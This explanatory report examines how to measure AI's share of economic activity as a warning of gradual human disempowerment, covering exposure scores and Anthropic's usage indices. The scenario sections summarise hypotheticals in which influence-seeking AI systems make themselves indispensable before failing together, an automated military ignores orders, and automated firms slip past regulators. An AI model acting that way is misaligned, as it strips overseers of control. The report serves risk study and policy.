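# Measuring how much of the economy AI runs, and what that says about the combined competence of AI systems

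## What kind of AI competence do slow-failure scenarios assume?

A slow-failure scenario is a catastrophe in which humans gradually lose influence as artificial intelligence (AI) takes over economic and social functions. Companies, governments and households hand over one function after another because AI systems cost less or work faster than people, and after some years people have little say in how their economy or their state behaves. Most writing about catastrophic risk from AI instead describes one very capable system that deceives its makers and seizes power quickly. Measurement is mostly a question for the slow scenario, because a process that takes years ought to leave traces in economic statistics.

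Two kinds of measure might show how far such a process has gone. The more familiar is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks on which researchers score one model or AI agent under test conditions. An AI agent is a system that takes a series of actions towards a goal with little human input between them. The other measure is an activity share, the fraction of some economic activity, such as code, transactions, decisions or output, that AI systems carry out. An activity share describes an economy rather than a single system, so it depends on prices, habits, law and trust as well as on what any model can do. Which measure is more useful depends on what slow failure requires of AI, and the first descriptions of it were not very explicit about that.

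### Three scenarios

Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) distinguishes goals that are easy to measure from goals that are not. A campaign can try many messages and keep the ones that win votes, but it has no comparable measure of whether it helped people work out how they ought to vote. Machine learning makes trial and error far more powerful, so it favours goals that people can measure. Firms pursue recorded profit, and police forces pursue fewer complaints and a stronger reported sense of security. For a while, people notice when one of these proxies goes wrong and fix it. Eventually the fixes become too complicated for human reasoning, and people hand the work to AI systems that have proxies of their own. Christiano expects that there will be no moment when everyone agrees things have gone off course, partly because people really will be getting richer for some time.

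The second, darker part of the same post is about AI systems that come to seek influence. They would score well in training because that is a good way to gain influence, and they would make themselves useful until society could no longer recover if many of them failed together. The crash would be sudden, but society's dependence on the systems would build up slowly. Christiano also describes a quieter ending, in which military leaders give an order to a largely automated force and the force does not carry it out.

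In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, Andrew Critch (2021) describes a failure driven by firms. Software companies sell a management assistant that reads a client's cash flows, workflows and messages and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers find that it can do nearly all of their job, and firms that decline to use it fall behind. The most automated firms close deals faster and form a small economy, trading with one another in materials, property, construction and utilities. One of them builds a version of the software that can do engineering, including upgrades to the management assistant. Critch calls the resulting network the production web. It sells people many goods at very low prices, which makes it hard to prove harm in court, and even the firms' boards cannot tell whether the firms still serve anyone. Eventually the web uses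 up resources that people need but machines do not, such as arable land and drinking water.

Critch then varies the story. In one version, engineers lose their jobs before managers do. In another, the banks automate themselves and keep the firms as customers. In the fastest, autonomous trading organisations compress most of the decline into little more than a year. The ending hardly changes. The variations are meant to show that competition to produce drives the process, and that it matters little which firm or system takes which step. Aligning or shutting down any one of them would therefore not be enough to stop it.

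Jan Kulveit and colleagues develop the idea most fully in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a version of which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML as *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*. They start from the premise that economies and states serve people tolerably well at present, and that something must be keeping them that way. *Gradual disempowerment*, a summary by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, lists three factors: people vote, consumers choose what to buy, and large institutions cannot run without human labour and thought. The last factor is the distinctive part of the argument. A government that depends on its citizens' work has a reason to keep them healthy and reasonably content. If AI does the work, that reason weakens, even if no AI system disobeys anyone.

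The handover looks like success to the people who begin it. A financial firm deploys AI traders that beat human ones, and its rivals copy it. Later, a corporate board tries to depart from its AI's advice, and the share price falls because the AI had the better strategy. Problems in one system can also spread to another, since rich economic actors have long had influence over governments.

### What the scenarios require of the technology

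None of the three texts specifies the AI involved, so readers have to infer its abilities from the plot. The clearest requirement is that AI can compete with people in most roles. Kulveit and colleagues expect more competitive machine alternatives in almost all societal functions, including economic labour, decision making, art and companionship. That condition is demanding, but it applies to machine alternatives taken together, so different products can meet different parts of it. Critch's web, for example, contains management software, engineering software, negotiating software and robots. The first part of Christiano's text requires less still, because its AI systems need only outperform people at goals that someone can score, and much of what goes wrong results from their weakness at everything else.

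Firms also compete on price. Critch's firms replace their staff with software and robots that work faster and more cheaply. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, argues more generally that the most advanced model costs too much for the vast majority of tasks, so businesses often buy a cheaper one that is good enough. The competence an AI system needs for a given job may therefore be well below that of the best available model.

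The literature on these scenarios pays too little attention to reliability. A firm has to trust an AI system before leaving it to run without checking every step, but nobody names an error rate at which that happens. Christiano even allows for spectacular failures along the way, such as an automated company that takes the money and runs, and supposes that deployment continues because the remedies are expensive. Strictly, the scenarios only require people to trust AI, and people can trust it more than its record justifies. In *The Case for Low-Competence ASI Failure Scenarios* (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence), Ihor Kendiukhov (2026) goes further and complains that researchers neglect cases in which people handle AI very badly. In one of his examples, a programming error at OpenAI reversed the sign of the reward in a training run. The model learned to produce exactly the material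 that human raters had marked down, and the team noticed only after the run had finished. If people are that careless, AI can do damage with less ability.

The remaining requirement is that AI systems can work with one another. Tomašev and colleagues, who are the most specific about this, argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do any task people routinely do, may first arise as a patchwork of agents that each lack that range. Their example is a financial report. A coordinating agent asks a second agent to search for market news and company filings, a third to extract revenue and income figures from the filings, and a fourth, which can run code, to analyse the trend. The coordinator then writes the summary. No agent could have produced the report alone. Shared communication protocols let agents find one another's skills, and Tomašev and colleagues suggest that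 the spread of these protocols may matter at least as much as progress in the agents themselves.

So none of the scenarios needs a single model that beats humans at everything. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) reach the same view by considering control in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* They argue that more limited systems can become hard to control once people deploy enough of them or connect them to consequential decisions. The scenarios require only modest competence in their early and middle stages, when a warning would be of some use, but they later involve very capable AI. By the end of Christiano's, human reasoning can no longer compete, and Critch's fastest version has trading organisations that predict human institutions, including the stock market, with great accuracy.

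### Four quantities

Discussion of slow failure tends to slide between four things that can move separately:

- best-model capability: what the strongest existing model can do, as benchmarks try to measure it;
- aggregate AI competence: how well all the AI systems deployed in an economy, taken together with their links to one another, perform the functions given to them;
- activity share: how much of an activity those systems carry out;
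- decision authority: the practical power to set a goal, or to reject or reverse a choice, as distinct from carrying it out.

A laboratory that trains a stronger model and keeps it in-house raises best-model capability without changing aggregate competence. Aggregate competence can also rise without any improvement in the best model. *Role differentiation as ignition of a collective information engine* (2026) models a population of agents that share task queues, codebases and limited computing power. Agents that do the same thing at the same time get in each other's way, so each gains by doing something different, and pairs of roles such as coder and reviewer emerge without a manager to assign them. In this model, an operator can shift the whole group into coordinated work just by improving the routing or protocols, or by reducing noise in the channel between agents. The agents themselves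 don't change, so testing each one separately would miss the shift. Individual ability still matters, since crude agents can sustain a coder and a reviewer but not an organisation. How closely real fleets of agents follow the model is an open question, but the logical distinction between best-model capability and aggregate competence does not depend on the answer.

Competent AI systems can still do little of the economy's work, because adoption has its own costs. Tomašev and colleagues cite the productivity J-curve, in which firms first pay to reorganise around a new technology and measured productivity dips before it rises. While agents remain hard to deploy, their share of activity can stay low even if they are good. That share can also rise for reasons unrelated to quality, such as a price cut, and a raw share counts poor work along with good.

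The difference between how much work AI does and how much it decides is probably the easiest to overlook. AI might write nearly all of a company's software while people choose what to build and reject what they dislike. A credit-scoring model does very little work but determines who gets a loan. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) argues that AI systems often function as the decision-makers even where people formally have the final say, because the systems shape the options people choose from. Something similar can happen in private life. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a large study of real conversations with AI assistants, found users who treated the assistant as an authority and appeared to follow its scripts word for word in personal, value-laden decisions. The potential for this kind of disempowerment also rose over time in user feedback data, though the study could not establish why. No institution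 had transferred any power to AI in these cases, and a count of tasks done by AI would record them as ordinary advice.

### Competence or delegated authority?

Accounts differ on which of these quantities causes the harm. In Critch's account, competence comes first. Firms hand over decisions because the software makes better ones, rivals have to follow, and people lose authority as a by-product. On that view, a measure of how well and how cheaply AI performs would give early warning of changes in the other quantities.

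Sienicki and Sienicki treat the transfer of authority as a pathway of its own. AI systems acquire consequential authority, meaningful human agency erodes, and realistic means of restoring it disappear; only then is the loss permanent. Delegation alone does not amount to disempowerment in their scheme, because people may keep the right to decide, the option of replacing the system, and institutions able to revise the arrangement. They also express the general problem as a gap,

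G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t),

where C_AI is the consequential capability of AI systems at time t and C_control is the combined capacity of developers, governments and other institutions to understand, monitor and interrupt what those systems do. The gap widens whenever capability grows faster than control. Neither term has an agreed unit, as they admit, and a widening gap may still leave a safe margin, so the formula is shorthand and nobody can yet calculate it. It does make plain that a measure of AI competence supplies, at best, one of the two terms.

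Tom Davidson (2025), in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, doubts that competence and delegation are enough, even together, to disempower humanity. If AI does all the work, people still own the capital, so all income goes to human owners if AI systems draw no wages. If the systems do draw wages, competition among easily copied workers may push those wages down to subsistence, or governments can tax them. Davidson accepts that this points to extreme concentration of wealth and power among a few people, but not to the disempowerment of everyone. He thinks that would require misaligned AI systems, meaning systems that pursue ends their users do not want. He guesses that a world in which alignment works and all humans lose power anyway is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misalignment. He adds that handing decisions to aligned AI could be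 very good, and that refusing to do so could be a grave mistake.

A reply beneath the post, *Also very rough response*, asks whom the AI systems would be aligned to. If a government's systems serve the state in general, the result may be a state in which no human holds real power, and officials will simply approve what the systems produce. If they serve one particular leader, a republic has become a personal dictatorship. This objection seems fair for governments, where the interests of "the state" can diverge from those of any actual person. It is weaker against Davidson's argument about ownership, and he already concedes the possibility of dictatorship, which is a form of concentrated power.

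The most defensible reading is that people hand over functions to AI systems because the systems are competent, but whether the result is a disaster depends on who holds authority and whose interests that authority serves. The share of economic activity run by AI therefore can't show by itself whether a disaster has happened. If the share were 90%, people might be well served by systems they could still remove, or they might have lost the ability to remove them.

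### The indicators proposed in *Gradual Disempowerment*

Kulveit and colleagues suggest measurement as one remedy, and 80,000 Hours lists it ahead of regulation, taxation and the others. Section 6.2 of the Kulveit paper proposes figures for the economy, culture and politics. The right-hand column of the table below shows the quantity each figure comes closest to measuring.

| Field | Proposed indicator | Closest quantity |
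|---|---|---|
| Economy | AI share of GDP, as a category separate from labour and capital | Activity share |
| Economy | Fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems mainly make | Decision authority |
| Economy | Scale of spending by AI systems without supervision | Decision authority |
| Culture | Share of widely consumed content that comes mainly from AI | Activity share |
| Culture | Prevalence and depth of personal relationships between people and AI | Influence over people, a neighbour of authority |
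| Politics | Complexity of legislation, as a sign of whether people can still understand it | Human capacity for control |
| Politics | Role of AI in legal processes, policymaking and security forces | Activity share, and authority in part |
| Politics | Power of elections and similar mechanisms to change outcomes | Decision authority, on the human side |

The list covers the consequences of AI being good enough, without specifying how good it is. It omits the capability of the best model and includes aggregate competence only by implication.

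Whether any of these indicators would work as a warning depends on three properties. One is validity, which means that the indicator moves when the thing of interest moves and stays still otherwise. The fraction of corporate decisions made by AI seems close to what we want to measure, but someone has to decide what counts as a major decision and when AI has "mainly" made it. A deeper difficulty is distinguishing AI that extends human abilities from AI that displaces human influence, since the same hour of machine work could do either. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) reports this as the first of Kulveit and colleagues' research priorities. Another is to find the thresholds past which human influence is critically compromised. Without those thresholds, nobody would know when to worry, even with a perfectly accurate measure of AI's share.

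An indicator is timely if it changes while people can still act on it. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* warns that decreases in control may be too subtle to detect before people have given up their authority, and suggests forecasting from time series or long-running studies to detect them sooner. Timeliness also matters to sceptics such as Davidson, who argues that much of the work on gradual disempowerment can wait because people can understand a slow problem as it unfolds and respond with the help of better AI. That is reasonable only if people have some way to see the problem unfolding. Tomašev and colleagues recommend tracking growth rates in what groups of agents can do, since there may be no clear threshold to cross. But they also think a better system for distributing tasks among agents could produce a sudden jump, which an annual statistic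 would show late.

Finally, an indicator has to be hard to game. Christiano contrasts reducing reported crimes with preventing crime, and growing richer on paper with gaining effective control over resources. A society that is good at hitting targets will also hit any it sets for its disempowerment statistics. A company that wants to report fewer AI decisions can have a manager approve each recommendation with a click, which lowers the figure without changing who holds authority. Indicators can also fail without anyone cheating. In Critch's first version, the automated firms switch to purely digital currencies because banks are too slow for them, and regulators lose the paper trail that might have shown them what the firms were doing. In the version where the banks keep up, governments demand detailed reports on spending, and the firms' business gradually moves to countries that ask for less.

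## How is a job's exposure to AI calculated, and what does the figure mean?

Long before anyone proposed tracking disempowerment, economists were estimating how much of people's work machines could take over. Their main tool for AI is task exposure, the share of an occupation's tasks that raters think AI could speed up or perform. Claims that AI will affect a large percentage of jobs are usually based on this kind of figure. Researchers can calculate it before firms adopt the technology, so it could give a very early warning if it were accurate.

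### The list of tasks

Most exposure scores start from O\*NET, a database sponsored by the US Department of Labor that lists the tasks in each occupation. Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026), in *Who Counts as Exposed?*, used a version with 923 occupations and 18,796 occupation-task pairs. O\*NET also asks workers how often they do each task and how important it is, which lets researchers give more weight to the work that fills most of the day.

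The detail is necessary because broader descriptions mislead. O\*NET groups both casino cashiers and online merchants under "executing financial transactions". The cashier's task is to cash cheques and process card advances, normally in person, while the merchant's is to confirm an order by email.

According to O\*NET's *What's New?*, the August 2026 release revised 218 occupations and updated the emerging tasks of 49. The list changes with a delay, however, because much of the data comes from people already doing the work. Lund, Euyang and colleagues (2026) note in *AI Exposure Scores* that the list has no separate category for the data workers whose labour AI systems depend on. They also note that researchers studying Denmark or the United Kingdom first have to convert the scores from this American list to another classification of jobs.

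### The 2023 ratings

The most widely used scores come from Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023), in *GPTs are GPTs*, a study led from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. For each task, raters judged whether a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI system that ChatGPT runs on, could at least halve the time a person needs without lowering quality. Quality counted as equal if the recipient of the work would not notice or care that an LLM had helped. The raters chose between three labels:

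- E0: an LLM would not halve the time, or would make the result worse;
- E1: an LLM could halve the time by itself, through an ordinary chat window;
- E2: an LLM could not do so by itself, but software built on top of it could.

Tasks that needed image capabilities had a label of their own, which the study merged with E2. The labels then give three scores for an occupation, where E1 and E2 stand for the weighted shares of its tasks with those labels:

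α = E1

β = E1 + 0.5 × E2

ζ = E1 + E2

If a job consists of ten equally weighted tasks, of which three are E1, four are E2 and three are E0, then α is 0.3, β is 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.5, and ζ is 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7. α is a lower bound and ζ is an upper bound. Most later work uses β, which gives E2 tasks half weight because somebody still has to invest in the software.

Very different jobs can have a β of 0.5. A job with ten E2 tasks has that score, and so does one with five E1 tasks and five E0 tasks, although a chatbot alone could not halve the time needed for any task in the first job. Scores also depend on how tasks are weighted, and Eloundou and colleagues usually gave double weight to tasks that O\*NET calls core. If the three E1 tasks in the example were the only core ones, α would rise from 0.3 to 6/13, or about 0.46.

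Human raters and an early version of GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, each did the labelling. The humans were the researchers and annotators who had reviewed model outputs for OpenAI. The two sets of averages were close, with α at 0.14 for both, β at 0.30 for the humans and 0.34 for GPT-4, and ζ at 0.46 for the humans and 0.55 for GPT-4. The much-quoted result is that about 80% of US workers were in occupations with at least a tenth of their tasks exposed, and 19% were in occupations with at least half exposed.

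People and GPT-4 agreed only weakly on individual tasks. They agreed 80.8% of the time about which tasks were E1, but each gave that label to only about one task in seven, so two raters labeling at random at the same rates would have agreed about 75% of the time. The correlation between their E1 labels was only 0.22. The human raters also came from a narrow range of occupations, and mostly did not know which job an activity belonged to when they rated it. A score for a single task, or for a job with few tasks, deserves much less confidence than the national averages.

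Even an accurate score would not predict automation. If AI halves the time a task takes, a person may still do the other half, and Eloundou and colleagues deliberately made no distinction between helping workers and replacing them. That distinction is important in slow failure scenarios, where firms leave AI systems to work without checking every step, because a task can qualify as E1 even if a person reads every line of the result.

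### How the ratings have aged

The raters worked when the publicly available models were from the GPT-3.5 family. Researchers still use their labels more than three years later, though one might expect a new rating to find far more exposure. Mouchel and colleagues did a new rating in November 2026 with seven models that anyone can download. In their instructions, they assumed a system that can plan, browse the web and work in ordinary office software.

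Six of the seven new raters gave the E1 label to more tasks than the 13.5% that had it in 2023. But the new raters put only 12% to 24% of tasks in the class for tasks that need further software or image capabilities, compared with GPT-4's 41.4%. The average score fell from 0.348 to 0.311.

The instructions, the raters and the information given to the raters all changed together, so the figures don't show that AI can do less than it could in 2023. The new raters were also fairly small models. Mouchel and colleagues gave them news articles, research abstracts and facts about working conditions, and required each model to split a task into steps and judge the task by the step that takes the most time. Without this information and these instructions, the same seven models gave an average of 0.465.

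The half credit for E2 tasks makes an even larger difference. The table shows how many US workers, in millions, are in occupations that score above 0.5.

| Credit for tasks that need further software or image capabilities | GPT-4's labels of 2023 | Ratings by Mouchel and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.5 | 13.9 |
| Half | 36.2 | 39.0 |
| Full | 74.1 | 48.7 |

With the same GPT-4 labels, the number of exposed workers can be 5.5 million or 74.1 million, depending on how much unbuilt software counts. As Mouchel and colleagues say, no data can settle how much it should count today. Scores for individual jobs can also change a lot. In a version of the new index that they fitted to records of Claude use, the score for court reporters fell from 0.96 to 0.21, while the score for paralegals rose from 0.53 to 0.86.

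Exposure scores vary widely even when the 2023 instructions stay the same and only the model doing the rating changes. Yin, Vu and Persico (2026) tested this with recent frontier models in *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?* and found a 3.6-fold spread in average exposure. In IZA World of Labor's *Workers deserve more honest estimates of AI job risk*, one of the team reports that the share of occupations with high direct exposure ranged from 14% to 51%, depending on which of four models did the rating. Lund and colleagues report that disagreement was greatest for supervisors and for jobs that mix mental and physical work. Northwestern University's *Should AI Be Measuring AI?* quotes Yin's team calling the method circular, because the technology being studied is also the measuring instrument. The team recommends reporting results from several models, which would at least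 show the uncertainty.

### Observed exposure

Another approach is to look at what people already do with AI. In March 2026 Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory, economists at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, published a measure called observed exposure. It is the share of an occupation's tasks for which usage records show people already using AI. Software matches a sample of Claude conversations, and of requests that reach Claude from other companies' programs, to the tasks in O\*NET. Each task then receives a coverage score:

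coverage = [at least 100 work-related uses] × [β of at least 0.5] × a

Each square bracket equals 1 if the condition inside it holds and 0 otherwise. The factor a is 1 if people always hand the task to Claude with little further input (automation) and 0.5 if they always work on it jointly with Claude (augmentation). An occupation's observed exposure is the average coverage of its tasks, weighted by the estimated time each one takes.

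In the ten-task job above, seven tasks are E1 or E2 and so pass the second condition. Suppose that four of these have enough recorded use, two of them fully automated and two purely joint work. If all ten tasks take equal time, observed exposure is (1 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.5) / 10 = 0.3. It could never rise above 0.7, because the formula ignores any use of Claude for tasks that GPT-4 labelled E0 in 2023. So far this excludes little, since 97% of recorded use was for tasks labelled E1 or E2. It will exclude more as models learn to do tasks labelled E0.

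The β ratings show scope for AI in 94% of tasks in computer and mathematical occupations and 90% in office and administrative ones. Observed exposure in the computer and mathematical group was only 33%. Computer programmers had the highest figure of any occupation, 75%, and data entry keyers had 67%. About 30% of workers, including cooks and lifeguards, were in jobs with no coverage. The limits of current models explain only some of the gap between the ratings and observed exposure. For example, GPT-4 had rated authorising drug refills as fully exposed, and Anthropic agreed but had never seen Claude do it. Laws, missing software and the need for human checks can all prevent people from using AI for a task it could speed up.

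A task passes the usage test at about 0.0025% of the sampled traffic, no matter how many programmers still do it by hand. Observed exposure, including the 75% figure, therefore counts how many kinds of task people bring to Claude, and is weak evidence of how much of the work Claude does. It is not an activity share in the sense of the previous section. It can also understate AI use, because Claude's records don't capture a lawyer's use of a specialised legal product.

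### What Claude users report

In April 2026 Anthropic began asking users directly how much of their work AI could do, and in June it published about 9,700 responses, linked to the users' usage records. Respondents said what share of their work tasks AI could already do entirely on its own (reported exposure) and what share they expected it to do in twelve months (anticipated exposure). Nearly six in ten chose a higher range for the following year than for the present, and over a third expected AI to be able to do most or nearly all of their tasks by then.

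Reported exposure was higher than observed exposure and lower than theoretical exposure, the company's name for the 2023 measure. This order is to be expected from the three definitions, because workers may know of tasks that AI could do but that rarely appear in Claude's records, and because doing a task entirely alone is harder for AI than halving the time it takes.

The sample makes the levels unreliable, though. Around 30% of respondents had computer or mathematical jobs, against 4% of US employees, and only 12% were women. The survey also left out infrequent users, who may well have a lower opinion of AI.

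Differences within the sample are more informative. People with at least 15 years of experience put the share of tasks AI could do about ten percentage points lower than people in their first year of work, and often said this was because AI lacks judgement and knowledge of the situation. People who handed whole tasks to Claude gave higher estimates than those who worked alongside it. They may have learned what Claude can do by delegating to it, or they may have delegated because they already thought it was capable, and the survey doesn't show which.

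### Do the scores predict anything?

A useful exposure score should predict which tasks people will bring to AI. The 2023 scores do this only roughly. Mouchel and colleagues took the tasks that GPT-4 had rated feasible and compared those with recorded Claude use to those without. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, β scored 0.543 at ranking the used tasks above the unused ones, and the new ratings scored between 0.64 and 0.67. β was better at separating physical from non-physical tasks, at 0.815, but it gives little indication of which non-physical tasks people will give to AI first.

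Exposure is also only loosely related to the use of other AI products. *Partial Identification with Multiple Nonlinear Measurements of a Latent Regressor* (2026) compares a statistically corrected exposure score with workers' self-reported AI use in a 2024 survey. Across 333 occupations, the rank correlation was 0.28, which is far too low to infer adoption from exposure.

The evidence on employment is mixed, with the clearest signs among young workers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) used payroll records up to September 2025 and found a 16% relative fall in employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in exposed occupations, while employment among experienced workers held steady. The falls were concentrated in occupations where AI automates work. Anthropic found no systematic rise in unemployment in occupations with high observed exposure, but it found that the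 rate at which young people started jobs in them fell by about 14%. That drop was barely statistically significant, and some of those young people may have stayed in other jobs or gone back to education.

Results for the whole workforce conflict. A 2025 study by Jacob Dominski and Yong Suk Lee, cited by Lund and colleagues, associates ten extra points of exposure with a 5.6 to 8.5 percentage point fall in employment. But Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now* reports that the shares of workers in high-, medium- and low-exposure jobs barely changed in the 33 months after ChatGPT's release. One difficulty is that highly exposed occupations gained jobs during the pandemic in 2020 and 2021, as professional work went remote, so a later return to normal can look like job losses from AI. When *Partial Identification with Multiple Nonlinear Measurements of a Latent Regressor* leaves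 those years out, its negative estimate for employment disappears.

Scores based on usage also depend on where the usage records come from. In *Who Uses AI?*, Yin and Ogut (2026) ran the same employment analysis ten times, changing only the source of the records. The size of the estimated effect varied by a factor of 1.9, and its sign reversed when they replaced Claude's consumer conversations with its business traffic. Computer and mathematical occupations accounted for 32% of the consumer conversations but 3.4% of US employment. When they reweighted the records to resemble the workforce, the effect shrank by 93% for Claude and by 42% for Microsoft's Copilot. The same correction weakened the link between Anthropic's observed exposure and official projections of job growth by 45%. That link had been the main evidence that observed exposure predicts better than β.

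Exposure scores tend to agree when they measure similar things. *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?* (2026) gives a correlation of 0.83 between an LLM exposure score and an older index based on the abilities each occupation requires. But Lund and colleagues report that when Morgan Frank and colleagues (2025) examined a decade of scores, most were only weakly correlated and some moved in opposite directions. Some disagreement is unsurprising because earlier scores often concerned other technologies. In the 2023 study, measures of exposure to robots and of routine manual work were negatively correlated with exposure to LLMs. None of the scores Frank's team examined predicted the risk of unemployment well alone, but a combination of five older and newer frameworks did better, explaining 29.8% of the differences in that risk between occupations. A combined score may be a good predictor of who loses work,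 but it is harder to say what it measures about AI.

### How tasks fit together

All these scores add up tasks as if they were independent. Mert Demirer and colleagues (2026), whose theory Lund and colleagues summarise, instead treat work as a sequence in which AI takes over runs of consecutive steps. If five of a job's ten steps are E1, α is 0.5 whatever order the steps come in. But if the five are consecutive, AI can do them as one block, and the work changes hands at most twice. If they alternate with steps that only a person can do, the work changes hands nine times, and somebody has to explain or check something each time.

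Changes in employment may also be far from proportional to exposure. Anthropic cites a model by Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb in which employment changes only when AI has reached every task in a job. If that is right, an occupation's average exposure could rise for years with no visible effect on employment until AI reached the last few tasks. Eloundou and colleagues acknowledged that lists of tasks might misrepresent how people work, because some tasks depend on others and some skills may never be listed, and that their analysis would be largely invalid if so.

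Firms are meanwhile changing which tasks make up a job, and an exposure score based on last year's division of labour can't anticipate those changes. For Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), researchers interviewed people at 58 companies that use Claude. They heard about reduced hiring but few layoffs, and the most valuable uses often involved reorganising jobs around AI.

Exposure is a judgement of what a good model could contribute to one task at a time. As a measure of competence, it is closest to best-model capability, except that raters estimate it instead of testing it with a benchmark. Aggregate competence also depends on the connections between agents. In Tomašev and colleagues' example of the financial report, raters could reasonably label every step E1, but those labels would not cover whether one agent can pass the figures to the next without an error that nobody catches.

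## What do usage indices published by AI companies measure?

AI companies have records of what people ask a model to do and what it produces, which people who rate exposure can't see. A usage index is a statistic that a company regularly compiles by classifying these records. The most detailed is the Anthropic Economic Index, whose methods also underlie observed exposure. Its first figures date from January 2025, and Anthropic last updated it in June 2026.

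### From a conversation to a statistic

*The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues, 2026) sampled one million conversations from Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, and one million records from its API (application programming interface), which other firms' software uses to send requests to Claude. Both samples came from a single week in November 2025. The chat sample contains whole conversations, but each API record contains only one request and its reply. The data don't link an API request to those before and after it, so a long job appears as unconnected records.

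A Claude model classifies each transcript using a fixed set of questions, and Anthropic's economists work from the totals, so nobody has to read private conversations. The system also withholds results for very small groups, such as a task with only a few conversations in a given country.

One question asks which O\*NET task the conversation most resembles. Another asks how the person and Claude divided the work, with five possible answers:

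- directive: the person hands over a whole task, such as translating a document, with minimal back-and-forth;
- feedback loop: the person hands over a task and sends corrections, for example asking Claude to edit an email and then to make it more casual;
- task iteration: the person and Claude work through a task together;
- learning: the person asks for information or an explanation;
- validation: the person asks for comments on their own work.

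Directive conversations and feedback loops count as automation, and the other three types count as augmentation. A few per cent of conversations fit none of the five. Feedback loops and task iteration are hard to tell apart, since in both a person reads a draft and asks for changes. The headline split between automation and augmentation therefore depends on how the model classifies these conversations.

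### The five primitives

A request to translate a paragraph into French counts as automation, although Claude has very little to decide. Appel and colleagues therefore measured autonomy separately in January 2026, as one of five new measures they call economic primitives. The table gives their estimates for November 2025.

| Primitive | What Claude estimates | Chat | API |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complexity | Time a person would need without AI | 3.1 hours | 1.7 hours |
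| Complexity | Time the person needs with AI | 15 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Skill | Share of requests the user could have managed alone | 88% | Higher |
| Purpose | Share of use that is for work | 46% | 74% |
| Autonomy | How much Claude decides, from 1 (none) to 5 (extreme) | 3.4 | Lower |
| Success | Share of tasks that Claude completed | 67% | 49% |

The skill measure also includes the years of schooling a reader would need to understand the prompt and the reply. To check the chat classifiers, a researcher rated a small set of conversations that users had submitted with feedback, and the team revised or dropped classifiers that disagreed too much with these ratings. For the API, the team used internal and synthetic data. Most of the estimates are rough, and Appel and colleagues claim only that the measures are directionally accurate, so a higher score should indicate more of what is being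 measured even if the level is wrong.

In June 2026 Anthropic replaced the one-week samples with continuous sampling, and the results show that a single week can easily be unrepresentative. Personal use made up about 35% of conversations on weekdays and almost 50% at weekends. Tax questions were eight times as common on 14 April, the day before the US filing deadline, as on an average day in May.

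The June edition also sorts conversations into more than 30 types of output. Explanations were the most common, at 17% of conversations, followed by documents and reports at 15%. Anthropic was already using the five-point autonomy scale in January, but the output labels let it compare how much people delegate in different products when they want the same type of output.

### Why automation did not keep climbing

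The best-known figure in the series is from September 2025, when *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025) found automation in 77% of API records and augmentation in 12%. In chat, automation had just overtaken augmentation. Both automation figures then fell, even though models were improving quickly. The table shows percentages of sampled conversations or records, with a dash where there is no figure.

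| Sample | Automation, chat | Augmentation, chat | Automation, API | Ten most common tasks, chat | Ten most common tasks, API |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 41 | 55–56 | – | 21 | – |
| March 2025 | 42 | 55 | – | – | – |
| August 2025 | 49 | 47 | 77 | 23 | 28 |
| November 2025 | 45 | 52 | about 75 | 24 | 32 |
| February 2026 | 44 | 53 | sharply lower | 19 | 33 |

The chat split for February comes from Business Data Solutions' *Anthropic Economic Index report 5* (2026), a summary of the March edition. The March edition, *Learning curves* (Anthropic, 2026), describes a slight rise in augmentation in both chat and the API, and a sharp fall in API automation.

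Part of the August peak came from a change in the model used to classify conversations. Anthropic had switched from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Sonnet 4, and when it ran the August conversations through the older model, automation came out at 45% instead of 49%. Measured with the same model, automation in chat had risen three points since March rather than seven, and it had probably not overtaken augmentation. Anthropic changed the classifier again, to Sonnet 4.5, before the four-point fall in November. It says, correctly, that changes of classifier tend to have modest effects, but most of the movements in the series are also modest.

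Programmers were also moving from chat to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, whose requests appear in the API data. Between August 2025 and February 2026, the share of computer and mathematical tasks rose by 14% in the API and fell by 18% in chat. Such a move can lower the automation figure without anyone changing how they do a task. Suppose people automate 60% of coding chats and 40% of other chats. If coding falls from 40% of chats to 30%, overall automation drops from 48% to 46%. The move can't be the main reason for the November fall, though, because Appel and colleagues found a shift towards augmentation across a broad range of occupations. They suggest new features such as file creation and persistent memory had made it easier to work with Claude over several rounds.

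The users also changed. Between November and February, coursework fell from 19% to 12% of chats, partly because students in some countries were on holiday, and personal use rose from 35% to 42%. PPC Land, a marketing trade publication, notes that Anthropic was running Super Bowl advertisements at the time, which brought in many first-time users. Requests became more varied and coding moved out of chat, which helps explain why the ten most common tasks made up a smaller share of chats. Their share of API traffic hardly changed even as coding grew, because Claude Code splits a job into small requests that count as several different tasks.

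People who had signed up for Claude at least six months earlier were 8.7 percentage points less likely than newer users to hand over a task with a simple instruction, although Anthropic had once suggested that experienced users would automate more. These longer-standing users were more likely to go back and forth with Claude, and they had more success. People in countries with more Claude use per head also automate less, even after Appel and colleagues allow for differences in the tasks people bring. Early adopters may differ from other people in ways the data don't capture, but a low automation share need not mean that users find the model incapable.

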